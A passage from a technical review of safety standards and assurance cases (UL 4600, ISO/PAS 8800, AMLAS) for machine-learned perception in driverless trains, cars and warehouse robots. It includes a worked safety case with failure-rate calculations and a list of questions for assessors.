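*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* describes clause 8.4.1 in the voting draft of UL 4600, which UL (2019) released shortly before the first edition. The builder must report at least the rates of missed objects and ghost objects to support the claim that perception performs acceptably. The draft prescribes no particular perception test, so a builder could report that a detector misses 10 percent of people per frame and try to defend that rate as acceptable.

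The requirement to show robustness is just as general. In comments to NIST, the US standards institute, UL (2021) says a safety case requires evidence that the system is robust enough to mitigate foreseeable hazards. The scope of the third edition of UL 4600 includes misleading sensor data, biased training data, malicious physical acts and changes in the environment. The case therefore has to discuss both objections to certification, but the builder chooses the tests, their severity and the thresholds.

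Haxthausen and colleagues tried out the clauses on a driverless train. The test data for the platform-door monitor must include every kind of object found on platforms, from children to baggage trolleys, in equal proportions. Equal proportions suit a search for weak spots better than an estimate of the miss rate. They conclude that freight and metro trains could be certified at up to 120 km/h if each perception function has two channels, one conventional and one based on AI. They do not calculate the remaining risk, although they say full conformance requires it.

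Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, calculate the rate of dangerous failures for a detection system on low-speed freight trains. Under their assumptions, a design with three modules of two channels each stays below 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour. They consider SIL 3 out of reach for a single network. Their result is a design analysis, not a certificate, and it depends on the channels failing independently. They propose a statistical test for that independence.

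An assessor should ask how much dependence such a test could have revealed. For the earlier pair of detectors, which each miss 3 people in 10,000, a million test encounters without a joint miss show only that the detectors jointly miss fewer than 3 people in a million. That bound is 33 times the rate expected if their misses were independent.

### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 calls its version of the safety case an assurance argument. Hawkins's January 2025 report for BSI, the British standards body, develops one for the stop-sign detector discussed earlier, which had thresholds of 95 percent and 0.90. The report adds a fragment of the argument after each stage: safety requirements, machine learning requirements, data, training and verification. The documents from each stage serve as evidence.

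The safety requirements also limit false detections to less than 1 percent of frames. At ten frames per second, that still permits a false stop sign detection about every ten seconds, so the software that uses the detector's output has to filter out single-frame errors.

The data stage is the most instructive for an assessor, because Hawkins states five requirements and then checks each one against about 52,000 images from German roads. The last column gives objections that an assessor could raise:

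| Requirement | How the example meets it | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Images represent those from the vehicle's camera | Another camera with comparable performance and the same resolution | "Comparable" needs measurements |
| Only signs found on UK roads | Staff removed German signs that do not apply in the UK | Removing signs does not add missing British ones |
| Boxes contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained labellers and random checks | The checks need a maximum error rate |
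| Equal numbers of every sign in the UK regulations | One merged class for rare wildlife warnings, fewer speed-limit signs | Merging classes changes the requirement |
| Samples for every viable combination of conditions | Synthetic images where heavy rain was too rare | See the count below |

The conditions are rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage, which give 4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations. Covering every combination for all 43 sign classes would take 74,304 images, more than the data set contains, although some combinations are impossible.

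Moving from Germany to Britain is itself a distribution shift. Stop signs look alike in both countries, but British traffic drives on the left, so the signs usually appear on the other side of the image. None of the five requirements covers the sign's position, though a relevance requirement could easily include it if someone thought to add it.

The developers start training from a network previously used in an autonomous truck because they consider the driving scenes similar enough. They train many candidates, discard those that fail the requirements on internal test images, and choose the one with the best balance between missed signs and false detections. People outside the development team then create the verification data. This removes one source of bias, but the scores will still be too high if the verification images come from the same recordings as the training images.

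Hawkins states that the example covers only part of ISO/PAS 8800, shows one pass through the life cycle, and leaves hardware faults and errors in the software platform to other analyses. The example ends at verification, so it does not show how carmakers would monitor the detector on the road. It includes signs with minor and severe damage, but no stickers computed to mislead the network, a kind of attack that UL had already cited to NIST in 2021. The example therefore offers a method for handling foreseen variation within a stated domain in response to the two objections.

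### AMLAS

The University of York, where Hawkins works, also publishes a general method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). It is not specific to road vehicles, so the warehouse builder could use it directly. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the same stop-sign detector in six stages. The first five correspond to the fragments in the BSI report, and the sixth is to check whether the network still meets its requirements once it is part of the vehicle.

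Each stage comes with an argument template for the builder to fill in. Templates save work, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous. The first template also assumes that somebody has already derived the right safety requirements for the network, so the builder needs another way to derive a permitted miss rate from PL d.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) sets no thresholds either, but one of its examples requires a network to identify the presence of any person in an area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. If people appear in 5 percent of the images, a detector that never reports anybody is 95 percent accurate and passes. A builder who borrows the example should replace accuracy with a limit on missed people.

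### A case for the warehouse robot

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* proposes safety cases for mobile robots and similar machines as an alternative to looking up measures by SIL. In the safety case, the builder would argue that the measures chosen for the particular robot are sufficient. The researchers discussed the idea with experts from industry, the German accident insurers and standards bodies.

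The short safety case below is for the hypothetical robot with a laser scanner fitted. The scanner stops the robot for anyone who crosses the scanning plane. The detector is the only protection for everyone else, such as a worker leaning into the aisle from a ladder.

| | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In the mapped aisles, the protective stop fails dangerously less than 10⁻⁶ times an hour | Claims 2 to 6 |
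| 2 | Equipment failures account for less than 4 × 10⁻⁷ of this | ISO 13849-1 calculation, certificate for the scanner |
| 3 | At most 3 in 10,000 people whom the robot meets are outside the scanner's plane | Reviewed recordings of 21,900 encounters, 2 of them outside the plane |
| 4 | The detector misses at most 2 in 10,000 of those people | 15,000 staged encounters without a miss |
| 5 | The detector cannot mute or delay the scanner | Design analysis, tests with deliberately introduced faults |
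| 6 | Claims 2 to 5 remain true in operation | Change control, performance indicators |

The argument for claim 1 is a sum. At 10 encounters an hour, missed detections contribute

10 × (3 × 10⁻⁴) × (2 × 10⁻⁴) = 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

and equipment failures bring the total up to the limit for PL d.

Adding up the risks lengthens the test from the 3,000 staged encounters calculated earlier to 15,000, which take 250 hours at one a minute. The earlier calculation assumed that the detector could use the entire permitted rate and that the share of people outside the plane was exactly 1 in 10,000. Two such people in 21,900 encounters are compatible with a true share as high as 2.9 in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence, so the safety case has to use that value. Claims 3 and 4 each hold with 95 percent confidence, so both hold with at least 90 percent confidence.

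The detector is still at usage level A1 for people outside the scanner's plane, so the builder also has to justify its class II rating. Without the scanner, claim 3 would disappear, claim 4 would cover everybody, and the test would need 50 million encounters.

### The two objections as defeaters

A defeater is a reason why an argument could fail. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) explains that arguments about trained networks are open to defeaters because nobody can specify the correct output for every input, so the builder has to infer safety from evidence about the network's design and performance. This inference can fail even when all the evidence is true. The builder therefore records each defeater next to the claim it threatens, and either answers it or marks it as unresolved.

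The adversarial objection is that a person wearing a computed pattern could be a counterexample to claim 4, because the detector may miss them even after passing all 15,000 staged encounters. The scanner limits the danger by stopping the robot for anyone on the floor, whatever they wear, but outside the scanner's plane only the detector can stop it. If the detector always misses the wearer, one such encounter outside the plane every 190 years per robot uses up the detector's whole share of the permitted rate. For a fleet of 50 robots, that is one every 3.8 years.

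Distribution shift leaves the test results true and breaks the link between them and the claim. Suppose the warehouse counts its stock for three days a year, and staff on ladders then make up 1 percent of the people the robots meet. Even if the detector performs as well as claimed, missed detections alone cause

10 × 10⁻² × (2 × 10⁻⁴) = 2 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour,

which is 20 times the limit. Averaged over the year, the three days add only 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, so an annual figure would largely hide them.

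Each document offers something against both defeaters:

| Document | Against a hostile pattern | Against a changed warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Proofs for small changes; a section on measuring adversarial robustness in the draft of Part 3 | Repeated proofs and tests on new images |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Evaluation of an attack's effect on safety; a back-up without AI | Data tied to the hazard analysis; incident statistics |
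| UL 4600 | Duty to argue that risk from malicious physical acts is acceptable | The same duty for changes in the environment; performance indicators |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Analysis of the network's weaknesses; attacks fall under ISO/SAE 21434 | Data life cycle; monitoring in the field |

Some of this answers part of a defeater. The non-AI back-up answers the adversarial objection for everyone who crosses the scanner's plane. The builder can answer the stocktaking example by parking the robots for three days, which makes stocktaking an exclusion under UL 4600. The safety case must then show who parks them and what happens if that person forgets.

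Three points stay open:

- **How often somebody outside the plane wears a hostile pattern.** None of the documents offers a way to estimate this. A second distance sensor that covers the space above the scanner's plane would make the question less important.
- **Whether the staged scenes include every way of being outside the plane.** The hazard analysis limits the list to what its authors thought of.
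- **How long a change goes unnoticed.** Claim 6 depends on indicators that need time to collect data, and on people who report changes.

### The assessor's questions

An assessor can ask the questions in this order, because the answers to the first two determine how strong the rest of the evidence must be.

1. **What is the main claim?** It should name a function, a failure rate and a place. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires performance figures that are measurable on the network and also mean something in the risk assessment. A mean average precision of 0.90 passes only the first half of this test. Missed people per encounter pass both.
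2. **What stops the robot if the detector misses somebody?** If the answer is another network that receives the same camera image, the builder needs evidence that the two do not fail together.
3. **When did the builder set the thresholds?** A threshold dated after the test is weak evidence. Suppose a poor detector has a 5 percent chance of passing any one combination of metric and threshold. A builder who tries 20 independent combinations has a 64 percent chance of finding one that it passes.
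4. **Where do the test images come from?** They should not share recordings or people with the training images. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for AI assessments, also asks whether the training data are statistically representative, or why they need not be. A collision detector may, for example, train on more near-collisions than occur in reality. The test data for a miss rate have no such excuse unless the builder corrects the proportions.
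5. **How large are the changes in the proofs?** Proofs that cover only a few brightness steps are weak evidence against darkness, dust or a patch.
6. **Who is the attacker?** "Tested against adversarial attacks" is weak evidence if the report does not describe the pattern and what its designer knew about the detector.
7. **What did the builder exclude, and who enforces the exclusion?** A rule that keeps ladders out of the aisles needs a named person and some record that people follow it.
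8. **What result would make the builder withdraw a claim?** If no indicator has a threshold, the case cannot respond to anything that happens after delivery.

The TÜV AUSTRIA audit catalogue for machine learning combines the first and fourth questions. It links a statistical definition of the application domain to a risk-dependent minimum performance. An assessor can apply the same rule without the catalogue by rejecting any performance figure reported without a description of the population it was measured on.

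### What a certificate covers

Besides its SIL 2 and PL d assessments, UL Solutions offers to prepare robot builders for review by an inspection laboratory that belongs to Halos, the chip maker Nvidia's safety programme. Its description names no robot that has passed with a learned person detector in its protective stop. A buyer who hears that a product is "certified" should therefore ask for the certificate and look up the function, the level and the conditions. These invented examples differ greatly in what they reveal about the network:

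| Wording on the certificate | What it reveals about the network |
|---|---|
| Protective stop by laser scanner, PL d | Nothing, because the network is outside the certified function |
| Processor and software for running neural networks, SIL 2 | The computer runs the network as designed, including any misses the network has learned |
| Management system for AI, ISO/IEC 42001 | Nothing about a particular product, since the certificate covers the company's processes |
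| Person detection for protective stop, PL d, up to 2.5 metres, at least 20 lux | The certification body accepted evidence about missed people under these conditions |

Only the last certificate would support claim 4, and the buyer would still need the evidence behind it to check whether "person" includes somebody on a ladder. A UL 4600 assessment may not provide that evidence. According to Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the assessment report states how far the product conforms to the standard but does not include the contents of the safety case, and the builder does not have to show the case to anyone outside the company. A warehouse operator who wants to know which aisles, lamps and clothes the evidence covers should therefore write access to the safety case into the purchase contract.
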